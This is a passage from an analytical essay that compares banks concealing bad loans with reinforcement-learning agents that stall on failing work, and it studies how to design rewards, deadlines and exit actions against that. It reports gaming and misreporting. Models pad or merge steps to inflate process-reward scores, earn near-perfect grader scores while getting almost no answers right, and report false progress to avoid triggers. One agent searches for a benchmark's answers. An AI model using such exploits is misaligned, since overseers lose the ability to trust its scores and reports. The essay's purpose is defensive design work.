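The right-hand side approaches zero as a fix becomes less likely. With interest on the recorded loss, the agent whose bug may be unfixable again does best by giving up after 67 failed steps, even at γ = 0.99.

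A designer could get the same result by penalizing the agent an extra 0.1 for every step spent in the failing state. Either way, the training software needs a signal that the work is failing.

### Who estimates the loss?

To record an expected loss early, the designer needs to know what the work would score if the episode ended now. Many algorithms already learn a value estimate, but it predicts the return under the agent's current policy. If the agent stalls at a penalty of 0.05 per step, an accurate estimate for the failing state is −5. If waiting carries no penalty, the estimate is 0 and no loss would be recorded, much as a bank that plans to keep lending to the builder expects no default.

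A learned estimate also changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using predictions of an answer's remaining length as a potential, but acknowledges that the usual guarantee does not apply directly if the predictions are updated along with the policy. According to Bahrpeyma, the theory allows a changing potential as long as the same number is added on arriving in a state and subtracted on leaving it. If the software records a loss of 10 when the work fails, then revises its estimate and reverses only 4 at the end, the agent is left with an extra penalty of 6 unrelated to the task.

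For language models, the natural source is a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the work. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained one without access to correct answers and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The mathematics model averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for a version trained by checking its final answers against the correct ones. In that run, the process reward model worked through the steps but gave only one grade for the whole solution.

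Rewards for individual steps are easier to exploit. Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 if the whole solution passed. A wrong solution with three good steps out of five earns 0.24. If the model adds fifteen trivial but correct steps, it earns 0.36 for the same wrong answer. If it merges everything into one step and the grader accepts that step, it earns 0.4. Rahman and colleagues report that models did both to raise their scores. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) names step-splitting as a weakness of its method, which finds steps by searching for the word "Step" and a number.

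When training adds up the step scores, every approved step works like an alive bonus. A grader that gives 0.1 per step would give an agent 10 points over a hundred steps of plausible activity, enough to offset the final penalty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that adding up step scores is a primary cause of this kind of exploitation, and that using the lowest future score instead greatly reduces it. Extra good steps can't raise a minimum, but an agent that never submits also keeps the bad final score out of it, so using the minimum discourages stalling only if the grader gives waiting a low score.

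The potential-based form works better when the agent persuades the grader to raise its estimate, provided the episode properly ends. Raising the estimate from −10 to −2 gains the agent 8 immediately, but ending the episode then reverses only 2 of the recorded loss instead of 10, so the agent's total reward is unchanged.

Leaving the loss in place at a cut-off removes that protection, because the grader's last estimate becomes the score. In the undiscounted example, an agent that raises the estimate to −2 and continues until the cut-off loses 2 from the estimate and 5 from continuing, instead of the 10 it would lose by ending. The German banks had the same opportunity to influence the estimate through their own ratings, and training may give an agent far more practice at doing so. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against step-level graders earned nearly perfect scores while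 getting almost none of the answers right. An estimate that counts at the cut-off should therefore come from something the agent can't influence, such as tests it hasn't written.

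## Do deadlines and automatic triggers work?

Deadlines and automatic triggers can stop a bank or an agent from waiting, but they work poorly when the party being judged supplies the measurement or decides when the deadline period begins. Spanish banks cleared old bad loans faster after the ECB published a timetable for setting aside funds to cover them. In the United States, regulators had to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels, but in the 2008 crisis the banks' accounts showed the fall too late. Trainers of language models now similarly penalize long or repetitive attempts, though one recent version doesn't penalize attempts that fail completely.

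### Europe's timetable for bad loans

A timetable bases loss recognition on how long a loan has been bad rather than on an estimate of how much it will lose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/630* (2019) sets the minimum share of a bad loan that a bank must cover, based on how long ago the bank classed it as non-performing. Provisions and write-offs count as cover, and the bank must deduct any shortfall from its capital. The required share rises fastest for unsecured loans and slowest for loans secured by property, which keeps some value for longer.

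The last column applies these shares to the builder's loan of 10, assuming that the unfinished building secures 4 of it:

| Year after the loan is classed as bad | No collateral | Property | Most other collateral | Cover needed for the builder's loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 35% | 35% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 55% | 8.2 |
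| 7 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 8.8 |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 9.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 9.4 |
| 10 onwards | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 |

A bank that made no provision would lose 7 of its capital by the fourth year. A bank that set aside 6 at the start would have a shortfall of only 1 in the fourth year, but by the tenth it would have to cover the remaining 4 as well, even if it could still sell the building for 4. So even a bank that has recorded its loss honestly has a reason to sell the building or the loan.

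The regulation blocks several ways of delaying the deadline. If the bank sells the loan, the original date still applies to the buyer. The first concession to the borrower freezes the required share for a year but doesn't postpone full cover, and later concessions don't freeze the share at all. After a concession, the loan remains classed as bad for at least a year and then spends at least two years on probation.

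The regulation also covers the builder's case, because it counts a new loan as a concession if the borrower uses it to make payments on an old one that would otherwise have gone bad. But a concession alone doesn't start the timetable. Someone, usually the bank, still has to class the loan as non-performing. Portugal's older rules also raised provisions in steps as a loan became more overdue, and banks there under-reported most just before the steps. The European timetable gives banks a similar reason to delay classifying a loan as non-performing.

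### What the timetable changed

The ECB published its own timetable in March 2018 as guidance, asking banks to follow it or explain why not. *Bank Supervision and Non-Performing Loan Cleansing* (Baskaya, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect in Spain, using the central bank's loan records. The guidance was strictest for loans that had been bad for a long time, so the researchers could compare older bad loans with newer ones.

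Banks disposed of old bad loans faster afterwards. A loan's age had been associated with a 1.5 percentage point higher chance of disposal, and this rose to 3.2 points. More profitable banks disposed of more, probably because they could better afford to record the losses.

Banks with older bad loans also lent less, asked for more collateral and ended more lending relationships. Their borrowers' employment and investment grew more slowly, by 0.7% and 1.3% respectively for a typical difference in exposure to the policy. The effects were larger for risky firms. Baskaya and colleagues see this as a better allocation of credit, although some of the risky firms may have been sound.

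Fiordelisi, Lattanzio and Mare (2023), in *How binding is supervisory guidance?*, compared European banks' subsidiaries in developing countries with local banks that the European rules didn't cover. In 2017 the subsidiaries' bad-loan ratios fell by 22–44% relative to the local banks', depending on the comparison, and fell further in 2018. The subsidiaries didn't lend less, but they charged higher interest, mostly in countries with weaker bank regulation.

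That result is weaker evidence for deadlines than it looks. The ECB's March 2017 guidance contained no numerical targets, and the proposed timetable came out only that October. Much of the fall in 2017 was therefore probably a response to general pressure from supervisors.

Fiordelisi and colleagues also find that the 2019 regulation added little to the guidance. But the regulation applies only to loans made from 26 April 2019 and requires no cover for the first two years after a loan goes bad, so it couldn't have forced a bank to cover anything before April 2021. Their data end in 2019, so the study can test whether banks acted in anticipation of the binding deadline, but not whether the deadline itself works.

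More recent figures are encouraging but have no comparison group. *A risk-based approach to assess NPLs* (Carvalho and Frison, 2026) reports that bad loans and similar exposures subject to the ECB's timetable fell from nearly €500 billion in 2020 to about €180 billion at the end of 2024. That timetable covers loans made before the regulation took effect, so no new lending enters the pool, and some of the fall would have happened anyway. The number of banks subject to extra capital requirements for insufficient cover fell from 22 in 2021 to nine in 2025.

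Discretion has also gradually returned. The ECB lets banks reduce their shortfall on certain loans if they meet set criteria, and banks submit many requests. Carvalho and Frison write that the ECB will look more closely at the banks with the most material requests, so that an excessive number of requests doesn't result in "tricking the system". For smaller banks, the ECB (2025) has chosen a standard way for national supervisors to assess cover instead of a binding minimum.

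### America's capital triggers

Since 1991, US law has required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank runs short of capital. The measures get harsher as capital falls. A bank below the first threshold must submit a plan to rebuild its capital. When its tangible equity, a strict measure of the owners' funds, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally close it or take it over within 90 days.

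If the builder's bank records its loss at once, it has capital of 2 on assets of 94, or 2.1%, which is just above the lowest threshold. If it waits a year, its true capital is 1.6 on assets of 93.6, or 1.7%, and regulators should be closing it. But because it has lent the builder the interest, it reports capital of 8.5 on assets of 100.5, or 8.5%, which doesn't set off the trigger.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, counted more than 300 failures of insured institutions since 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. The full text, GAO's *Prompt Corrective Action*, concludes that the triggers did not prevent widespread losses to the fund during the crisis. Other indicators showed trouble earlier than the triggers did. Regulators often noticed the problems in time, but they responded inconsistently.

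American Banker's *GAO*, a news article about the review, explains why the triggers come late. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, and by the time capital crosses a threshold, it may be too late to save the bank. Among banks that eventually failed, those that had gone through corrective action didn't cost the fund much less than those that hadn't. This comparison leaves out any banks that the triggers saved, so it may understate the triggers' value.

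Better accounts might not have been enough. Gallemore (2022), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, studied US commercial banks during the crisis and measured how far each one's provisions lagged behind its bad loans. Regulators were less likely to close a bank or take severe enforcement action against it if its provisions were late. This held after he controlled for the bank's capital, earnings and bad loans, so the effect didn't arise only because late provisions made the bank look better capitalised.

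Gallemore thinks regulators used the unclear accounts to practise forbearance. Late provisions seem to have made uninsured depositors less responsive to a bank's performance, and a regulator can put off action more easily when depositors aren't withdrawing their money. The evidence is a correlation, and he can't fully rule out that some regulators were both relaxed about provisions and slow to intervene.

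Unlike a regulator, who may hesitate to impose a penalty, an agent's training code applies it every time its condition is met, unless the designer has built in an exception such as masking. It still matters who supplies the measurement that triggers the penalty.

### Agents that can see the deadline

Before using a time limit as a deadline, a designer has to decide whether the agent should know about it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this choice with what they call the "Last Moment" problem, the game described earlier in which the best plan is to jump into a trap on the last step. If the agent can't see the clock, every moment before the jump looks the same, so it can't tell which is last and does best by never jumping.

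One remedy is to give the agent the remaining time as an extra input, a number between −1 and 1. Across 19 simulated control tasks, this often improved both the results and the stability of training.

Sometimes a time limit exists only to restart training from varied positions. In that case, the learning code should treat the cut-off as if the episode continued. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot this way on 200-step episodes, and it then hopped for at least a million steps.

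In a small grid world, agents behaved differently depending on how their training handled the time limit. One goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20, each move subtracted 1, standing still subtracted nothing, and the episode stopped after three steps. An agent that could see the clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still. An agent that couldn't see the clock headed for the nearest goal even when it had no chance of arriving. An agent trained as if the episode continued headed for the better goal, however far away it was.

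If an agent with failed work can see the clock, it can recognise when there is too little time for a repair, but it can also work out exactly how long it has to hold out. Treating the cut-off as a continuation removes the benefit of holding out, but it relies on the agent's own estimate of what comes next, which Pardo and colleagues note must be reliable. If the agent has rarely experienced the penalty for ending with failed work, its estimate may not include that penalty.

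### Penalties for long attempts

A designer can also charge for length directly. *DAPO*, the training recipe that made the case for masking, later adds a penalty that grows as an attempt nears its limit. If |y| is the attempt's length in tokens, L_max is the limit and L_cache is the length of the stretch before it in which the penalty applies, then within that stretch

length penalty = (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache

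The recipe sets the length limit, L_max, at 20,480 tokens and L_cache at 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Shorter attempts get 0. Beyond that point, the penalty grows linearly until it reaches −1 at the limit, and attempts over the limit also get −1. An attempt of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty range and gets (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5.

The penalty is added to a score of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. At 18,432 tokens, a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5, while an attempt that overruns the limit scores −2. Finishing with a wrong answer now scores higher than overrunning the limit, and a right answer just under the limit still scores higher than a quick wrong one.

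The penalty also gives a reasonable rule for when to continue. Suppose the model has used 16,384 tokens and has identified its answer as wrong. Another 2,048 tokens would lower the score by 0.5, and a right answer would raise it by 2, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%. But the first 16,384 tokens carry no penalty, so a model that is hopelessly stuck after 2,000 has no reason to stop there.

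Adding the graded penalty raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. The penalty comes after masking in the paper's list of successive changes. If a trainer used both at once, masking would remove the attempts that pass the limit, along with their −1 penalty. A wrong answer at 20,000 tokens would score about −1.9, but one that ran 500 tokens longer would be left out of the update. A trainer who uses a graded penalty therefore has to count the attempts that pass the limit.

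### A penalty that a failed attempt can't feel

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, target stalling more directly. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1. The reward then loses 0.10 for each of these behaviours:

- giving up after fewer than three tool calls
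- using up a turn's whole token allowance without calling a tool or answering correctly
- repeating stock phrases that suggest the reasoning has stalled
- repeating a search, or making one that is nearly the same

The first three penalties apply only to unsuccessful attempts, so the agent can think for a long time without penalty if its final answer is right. It loses 0.10 for repeated searches even when the answer is right. A fully correct answer gets an extra 0.10 if the software didn't have to prompt the agent to use a tool.

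However, the reward can't fall below zero. If an attempt's answer is graded 0.3 and counts as unsuccessful, looping and using up a turn's allowance reduce its reward to 0.1. If the answer is graded 0, the reward stays at 0. A hopeless attempt that loops for 75 rounds therefore gets the same update signal as one that admits failure in the fourth round, so the agents with the most reason to stall lose no reward by doing so.

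Tai and colleagues added the floor so that a valid attempt wouldn't score less than one that breaks the rules by making several tool calls in one round, which gets 0. They could keep this order without the floor by giving rule-breaking attempts −0.5. The four penalties add up to at most 0.4, so rule-breaking attempts would still score lowest, and a failed attempt would lose points by stalling.

Incorrect attempts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every recorded point in training. That fits with stalling, but harder questions would produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't compare versions with and without the floor.

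### Charging along the way or at the end

*DAPO* penalizes length only at the end of an attempt. This works when every attempt has to end, the final score always counts, and later rewards aren't discounted; otherwise, the timing of the penalty matters.

Suppose the agent in the running example pays 0.15 for every step it waits after its work has failed. The designer could collect this at each step, add it all up and collect it when the agent ends the episode, or treat each payment as an instalment on the final penalty of 10. The instalment version is closest to a bank's provisions, which count towards the eventual loss. With γ = 0.99 and no cut-off, the returns are:

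| When the agent pays | End now | Wait 1 step, then end | Wait 100 steps, then end | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each step, on top of the penalty | −10 | −10.05 | −13.2 | −15 |
| All at the end, on top of the penalty | −10 | −10.05 | −9.2 | 0 |
| At each step, as instalments on the penalty | −10 | −9.9 | −7.3 | −7.3 |

Ending at once is the best choice only when the agent receives the penalty at each step. If it receives the whole penalty at the end, a short delay makes the result worse, but any delay of more than 75 steps makes it better, because discounting eventually shrinks the penalty faster than it grows. An agent that never ends receives no penalty. Even if a cut-off at 100 steps imposed the accumulated penalty, waiting would still be slightly better than ending at once, with a value of −9.2.

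Instalments bring the loss forward without adding to it, so the agent still gains by spreading the loss out. A bank also cares about instalments because they reduce the capital its regulator monitors. The European timetable adds to the loss as well when it requires the bank to cover money it could still recover.

Without discounting, an agent that waits 100 steps and then ends the episode receives a total penalty of 25 under either of the first two schemes, and 10 under the instalment scheme. People who train language models usually don't use discounting, so a penalty at the end works well enough for them if it also applies when the episode is cut off.

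A designer who copied the European timetable would also need a rule for handovers. A main agent that passes a failing task to a fresh sub-agent is like a bank selling a bad loan, so the clock should not restart when the task changes hands. The two free years would also reward delay, because an agent that gets 20 free steps after its work fails can wait them out and reduce its discounted penalty to 8.2.

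### What a fixed limit costs

A fixed deadline stops worthwhile work as well as hopeless work. At a running cost of 0.05 without discounting, the agent whose bug may be unfixable should give up after 67 failed steps if each step has a 4% chance of fixing a fixable bug, and after 97 if the chance is 2%. The same running cost leads the agent to stop at the right point in both cases, provided it can estimate its chances. A 67-step deadline suits the first case, but in the second it reduces the share of fixable bugs that get fixed from 86% to 74%.

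European lawmakers dealt with this by setting different timetables for different collateral. The timetable doesn't depend on why a loan went bad, so the hotel and the builder get the same one. The two free years protect the hotel, which will probably reopen within a year. Designers could likewise set limits by type of task, but they would need to know in advance how long each type takes.

In *Long-MDR*, the trained agent scored 42.3% on a set of difficult image questions with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use, and 35.7% with a limit of 50. The tighter limit may have lowered the score, but in the 50-round test Tai and colleagues also blocked access to pages containing the benchmark's answers, and they don't report doing so in the 75-round test.

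In one training attempt, printed in full, the agent had to count the life rings beside a hotel pool. It used all 75 rounds and answered correctly, but it spent at least eight of them searching online for the benchmark's own questions and answers. A 50-round limit would have ended that attempt, which may not have been a loss.

When limits are generous, work can expand to fill them, as it did for Song and colleagues' coding agent and Zhang and colleagues' search agents. This happened less with the agent in *Long-MDR*, whose average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7 as its limit rose from 25 rounds to 75 during training.

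Tai and colleagues raised the limit on rounds in stages because a weak agent wastes the extra rounds. In a separate run that allowed 75 rounds from the start, early results were no better than with 25, and later results got worse. Starting with a low limit keeps hopeless attempts short while they are most common.

### When the trigger relies on the agent's word

A trigger can avoid some of these problems by acting only when something has gone wrong. One example is the rule that forced search agents to answer after five useless results. It worked even though the agents themselves judged which results were useless. They had never trained on the consequences of those judgments, so none had learned to bias them.

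Training could change that. Suppose the software ends an episode, with the usual penalty of 10, once the agent has reported five failing steps in a row. An agent that keeps reporting progress never sets off the trigger, and it loses nothing if waiting carries no penalty. Training would then favour optimistic reports for the same reason that the builder's bank reports capital of 8.5%. Test failures would make a better trigger if the agent can't edit or skip the tests, although like bank capital they may reveal the problem late.

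Agents can show earlier signs of trouble, as American banks did. A stuck agent may repeat a command or search again for something it has already looked up. *Long-MDR* penalizes searches that share most of their words, but an agent could learn to avoid the penalty by rephrasing them.

Triggers based on early signs also cause more false alarms. If 25 of 100 attempts are hopeless, and a trigger stops 90% of those and 20% of the 75 sound ones, it stops about 22 hopeless attempts and 15 sound ones. If the trigger starts an independent test instead of ending the attempt, the 15 sound attempts are delayed only for the length of the test.

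## Does making failure cheaper to admit work?

Reducing the penalty for admitting failure can work, but a small reduction may backfire, and a large one encourages carelessness and false claims. Japanese banks cut lending to failing firms only when they received enough new capital to meet their requirements. For an agent, the equivalent is a "cannot complete" action with a smaller penalty than a failed attempt. This removes much of the reason to stall, but it can also lead the agent to quit tasks it could have finished.

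### Why harsh penalties lead to hiding

*Optimal design of bank bailouts* (Aghion, Bolton and Fries, 1999) compares tough and soft rules for closing troubled banks. The model assumes that a bank knows how many of its loans are bad but the regulator doesn't, and that managers can hide a bad loan by renewing it. A tough rule discourages banks from taking risks but gives them a reason to hide any losses. A soft rule gives them less reason to hide losses but encourages them to take risks.

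Suppose careless lending earns a manager a bonus of 1 and makes a failure 20 percentage points more likely. Hiding a failure carries an expected penalty of 6, because supervisors sometimes find out. If the penalty for admitting a failure is 10, the manager lends carefully but hides any failure. If it is 2, the manager admits failures but lends carelessly, because carelessness adds an expected penalty of only 0.4 (20% of 2), which is less than the bonus. Only a penalty between 5 and 6 produces both care and honesty. If the bonus rises to 1.5, no penalty for admitting failure can produce both.

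Employers have a similar problem with workers who know a project is going badly. In Levitt and Snyder's *Is no news bad news?* (1997), a worker chooses how hard to work, privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it to the employer, who can't observe effort or pay less than a minimum wage.

If the employer never cancels projects, it doesn't have to pay extra for honest reports. The worker's pay depends only on the final result, so the worker loses nothing by admitting that a project is going badly, and the employer can use the warning to arrange a backup. Cancelling a project changes this because nobody learns how it would have ended, and that result was the employer's only evidence of the worker's effort.

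The best contract with cancellation therefore pays most for success, least for a failure without warning, and something in between for a project cancelled after a warning. To put numbers on this, let success earn the employer 10 and failure cost 10, with a minimum wage of 0 and a personal cost to the worker of 0.2 for working hard. A lazy worker's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and a hard-working one gets the better of two such draws. Levitt and Snyder's formulas then give:

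| Employer's rule | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 1.20 | – | 2.53 |
| Cancel below a 34% chance | 1.64 | 0.56 | 2.85 |
| Cancel below a 50% chance | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.47 |

Projects with less than a 50% chance of success lose money on average, but the employer does best by letting some of them run. If the employer cancelled them all, hard work would be rewarded less often, and the employer would have to double the bonus for success to keep the worker trying.

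That takes a promise the employer will later want to break, because cancelling a project with a 45% chance of success avoids an expected loss of 1. If the worker knows that the employer will cancel every losing project, asking for warnings is less profitable than never asking. One solution is to let the worker decide, since the bonuses in the middle row lead the worker to cancel at the same 34%. An agent with a "cannot complete" action is in the same position as that worker. However, the model assumes that the worker estimates the chance of success correctly.

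### Paying banks to hand over bad loans

In *Preventing Zombie Lending* (2014), Bruche and Llobet ask how a regulator can get banks to give up bad loans without rewarding the banks' owners. Their earlier draft, *Walking Wounded or Living Dead?* (2011), describes a bank that has lent 100 to property developers, all now insolvent, and must repay 60 of its own debt in a year. The bank can seize the developers' land and sell it for 50 now, or wait a year for a 10% chance of getting 70 and a 90% chance of getting 30.

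As in the three-builder example, the owners gain by waiting, even though it lowers the expected proceeds from 50 to 34.

Now add a bank with the same debt whose loans are four-fifths bad and one-fifth sound, with the sound ones repaying in full. The owners' expected payoffs are:

| What happens to the bad loans | All loans bad | Four-fifths bad |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sells the land now | 0 | 0 |
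| The bank waits a year | 1 | 1.6 |
| The regulator buys them at 70% of face value | 10 | 16 |
| The regulator charges a fee of 36 and buys them at 97% | 1 | 1.6 |

A purchase without a fee gives both banks' owners a windfall. The fee cancels the windfall, leaving them exactly as well off as if they had waited. A slightly lower fee would give them a reason to take part. A healthier bank would stay out because it has too few bad loans to recover the fee.

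The regulator spends a net 11 on the bank whose loans are all bad, because it pays 97, collects the fee of 36 and sells the land for 50. The bank's creditors receive their full 60 instead of an average of 33. If the government already insures those creditors, spending the 11 saves it an average of 27 in insurance payments.

With many possible land prices, a single fee isn't enough, so Bruche and Llobet propose a menu in which higher fees come with higher prices for bad loans. Banks with more bad loans choose the higher price because they have more to sell. The regulator needs to know the bank's debts, what the loans would fetch now and how that value might change, but not how many bad loans the bank has. Forecasting the loans' value is the hardest part, although Bruche and Llobet argue that regulators already make similar forecasts for stress tests.

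Simpler rescues are easier to abuse. If a regulator asks banks how insolvent they are and gives each one enough money to recover, a bank with moderate losses will claim to be insolvent. *Bank Restructuring and Soft Budget Constraints in Financial Transition* models another danger, in which banks refinance unprofitable firms to win a government bailout, even if they have no other interest in keeping those firms alive.

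### New capital in Japan

Early in 1998, Japan's government put 1.8 trillion yen into 20 major banks. Most received 100 billion yen each, whatever their condition, because officials didn't want to reveal which ones were weak. This averaged less than 1% of the banks' assets, and most banks remained short of capital. In March 1999, the government gave 15 of them more than four times the 1998 total, or about 2% of their assets.

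The builder's bank is an example of why the size of a capital injection matters. After recording its loss, the bank has capital of 2. Suppose regulators require 6. With an injection of 2, the bank would still fall short, at 4, if it recorded the loss, but would report 10 if it hid the loss. With an injection of 5, it could record the loss and still have 7. A large injection therefore makes recording a loss safer for a bank, whereas Portugal's higher capital requirement made it more dangerous.

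Giannetti and Simonov (2013) tested this in *On the Real Effects of Bank Bailouts*, using data on Japanese listed companies. They compared loans to the same company from banks that had received capital and banks that hadn't, to rule out differences in demand for credit. They identified zombies by their unusually low interest payments, as Caballero and colleagues had.

Banks that met their capital requirements after an injection lent less to zombie companies and more to others. Banks that were still short of capital lent more to zombies and little or nothing extra to other companies, and the zombies that borrowed from them invested more. Giannetti and Simonov's 2011 working paper reports similar results under three definitions of being short of capital, which is reassuring because Japanese banks' official figures were unreliable.

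The comparison between banks is weaker. Whether an injection was large enough depended on how weak the bank was beforehand, and the weakest banks probably had the most bad loans to protect. Giannetti and Simonov control for lasting differences between banks, but not for every year-to-year change in a bank's condition. Their results support the theory that small injections backfire, but can't show exactly how much more capital the weak banks would have needed.

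### India exposes losses without new capital

India's asset quality review made banks record more losses but neither required them to raise capital nor guaranteed them any. The central bank expected investors to provide capital once the accounts were cleaner. Chopra and colleagues found that investors did not do so automatically, and that the resulting capital shortage led banks to take more risk by lending to zombie firms.

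According to the Government of India, banks added only about 0.19 rupees of capital for each extra rupee of provisions that the review revealed. Capital rose with provisions only at state-owned banks, which were receiving public money. The government put in 250 billion rupees in the first year and a total of about 2.5 trillion by March 2019. Banks with little capital shifted credit towards zombie firms the most.

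India's 2016 bankruptcy law had a similar weakness. It promised banks a faster resolution of failed loans, but a bank that admits a failure must immediately make a provision, which *Unearthing Zombies* puts at 15% of the loan, while any recovery comes later. A bank with little capital may be unable to afford the provision, even if admitting the failure would pay off in the end.

These cases suggest that a concession has to cover the cost of admitting failure at the time that cost arises. But Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) point out that there is still little causal evidence on which policies curb risky lending by weak banks. India also had no comparable review that was accompanied by full recapitalisation.

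### A cheaper exit for an agent

Give the agent an extra action, "cannot complete", which ends the episode with a penalty q that is smaller than the penalty L for failure. Let success be worth G = 10, with L = 10 and q = 4. If the agent has a chance p of success, submitting its work returns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. Giving up is better when

p < (L − q)/(G + L) = 6/20 = 0.3

An agent whose work has failed beyond repair now loses 4 by admitting it, down from 10. If q is that loss, waiting is better than admitting failure only when the running cost is below (1 − γ)q, which has fallen from 0.1 to 0.04. At the usual running cost of 0.05, waiting forever returns −5. That was better than admitting failure when doing so returned −10, but it is worse now that admitting failure returns −4.

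| Penalty for "cannot complete" | Gives up when its chance of success is below | Running cost needed to stop postponement | Steps it would wait for an unscored cut-off (γ = 1, c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.10 | up to 200 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.04 | up to 80 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.01 | up to 20 |
| 0 | 50% | any | none |

The right value of q depends on how much an unfinished task harms the user. If someone else can easily take over, a low penalty makes sense. Setting q at 0 just to stop postponement would make the agent abandon tasks with a 45% chance of success, so it may give up on far too many.

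But the designer can stop postponement without changing the 30% threshold. Adding 4 to every final reward makes success worth 14, failure −6 and "cannot complete" 0. The agent still gives up below 30%, because that choice depends only on the differences between the three rewards. It no longer gains by delaying "cannot complete", even when waiting has no penalty, because discounting doesn't change a reward of 0. The extra 4 must go only to attempts that the agent ends itself, not to those that hit an unscored cut-off.

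Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose essentially this rule for testing language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models guess partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under their rule, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. At t = 30%, a wrong answer loses 0.43, and the three scores equal the shifted rewards of 14, 0 and −6 divided by 14.

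### Do agents decline when they should?

A good way to stop is useful only if the agent recognises when to use it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed with one of them. For example, the agent might be told to summarise the approved 2024 draft of a law when the official register lists the approved version as 2025. The agent should then refuse or ask for clarification.

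An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and declines the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the models passed fewer than half. The tests date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better. But the ability to decline was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so general progress won't necessarily make models better at declining.

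Some agents declined too late. One was asked to cancel a flight and rebook, and it cancelled the flight before checking whether there was a suitable replacement. There wasn't, so the traveller was left with no flight, though the agent did report the problem. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because they check which tools the agent used as well as what it told the user. A designer who rewarded agents just for saying "cannot complete" would have rewarded this one.

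These tests measure whether agents notice a flaw. The sound tasks are fully specified and the agents have the tools they need, so we can learn little from the results about whether agents abandon tasks that are difficult but possible. The researchers also didn't train agents with an easier way to admit failure, and such training could change how often agents use it.

### Quitting too early

When an agent can quit, a per-step penalty can make it quit too early. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 10 over a 200-step task before the agent gets a result. If the penalty for quitting is 10, the agent should start when its chance of success is above 50%, but if the penalty is 4, that threshold rises to 80%. These thresholds are correct if the penalties match the real losses, but a designer who chose the per-step penalty merely to prevent stalling has also made the agent too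 quick to give up on long tasks.

The exit also gives the agent less reason to work carefully, as soft closure rules do for banks. Suppose a quick method succeeds 40% of the time and a careful one 60%, but the extra work lowers the careful method's payoff by 3, and the agent can tell when its work has failed. Without the exit, the expected payoff is −2 for the quick method and −1 for the careful one. With the exit, the payoffs are 1.6 and 1.4, so the agent does better with the quick method.

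The exit can also interfere with learning during training. An agent that succeeds at a type of task 10% of the time averages −8 by trying, so it scores better by taking an exit at −4. Training then makes exits more common, and the agent gets less practice at something it might have learned to do well. The simulated cars that froze before learning to steer had a similar problem. A designer could leave out the exit until the agent has had enough practice, or start with q close to 10 and lower it gradually.

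Tai and colleagues discouraged their image-search agent from giving up early by deducting points when it quit after fewer than three tool calls. An agent could avoid that deduction by making three pointless searches. A better check is to refuse a random 5% of the agent's attempts to quit, make it continue, and record how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in more than 30% of those cases, it is clearly quitting too early. Similarly, in Levitt and Snyder's model, an employer can come close to the ideal outcome by occasionally letting a doubtful project run and paying a very large bonus if it succeeds.

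### What should qualify for the lower penalty?

A bank in Bruche and Llobet's scheme must hand over a loan to get paid for it, so it can't get the money just by claiming to be in trouble. An agent that exits gives up its chance of success, which discourages false claims when that chance is good, but not when the agent is merely underconfident or the task is long.

The designer can reserve the lower penalty for obstacles that the software can confirm, such as a missing file, a broken search tool or contradictory instructions. If the penalty is 4 for exiting because of a confirmed obstacle and 9 for any other exit, the agent gives up without an obstacle only when its chance of success is below 5%. The software should check that the obstacle existed before the agent started, because otherwise the agent could get the lower penalty by deleting the file itself.

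Many hopeless tasks have no such obstacle, because the bug is simply too hard for the agent. The agent then has to decide whether to quit based on its own confidence, which can be wrong in either direction, as it was for two of Zhang and colleagues' search models. If an agent has a 60% chance of success but estimates 25%, it will quit and lose 4, when trying would have earned 2 on average. If it has a 10% chance but estimates 40%, it will submit and lose 8 on average instead of 4.

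The refused exits can help train better estimates. The agent can report its chance of success before each exit, and the software can deduct the squared error of that estimate whenever it makes the agent continue. An agent with a 20% chance then loses least, on average, by reporting 20%. But if the software scored those attempts only on the estimate's accuracy, the agent could report 0% and fail on purpose for a perfect score. The software should therefore still give 10 for success and −10 for failure, so that the agent loses far more points by failing deliberately than by giving an inaccurate estimate.
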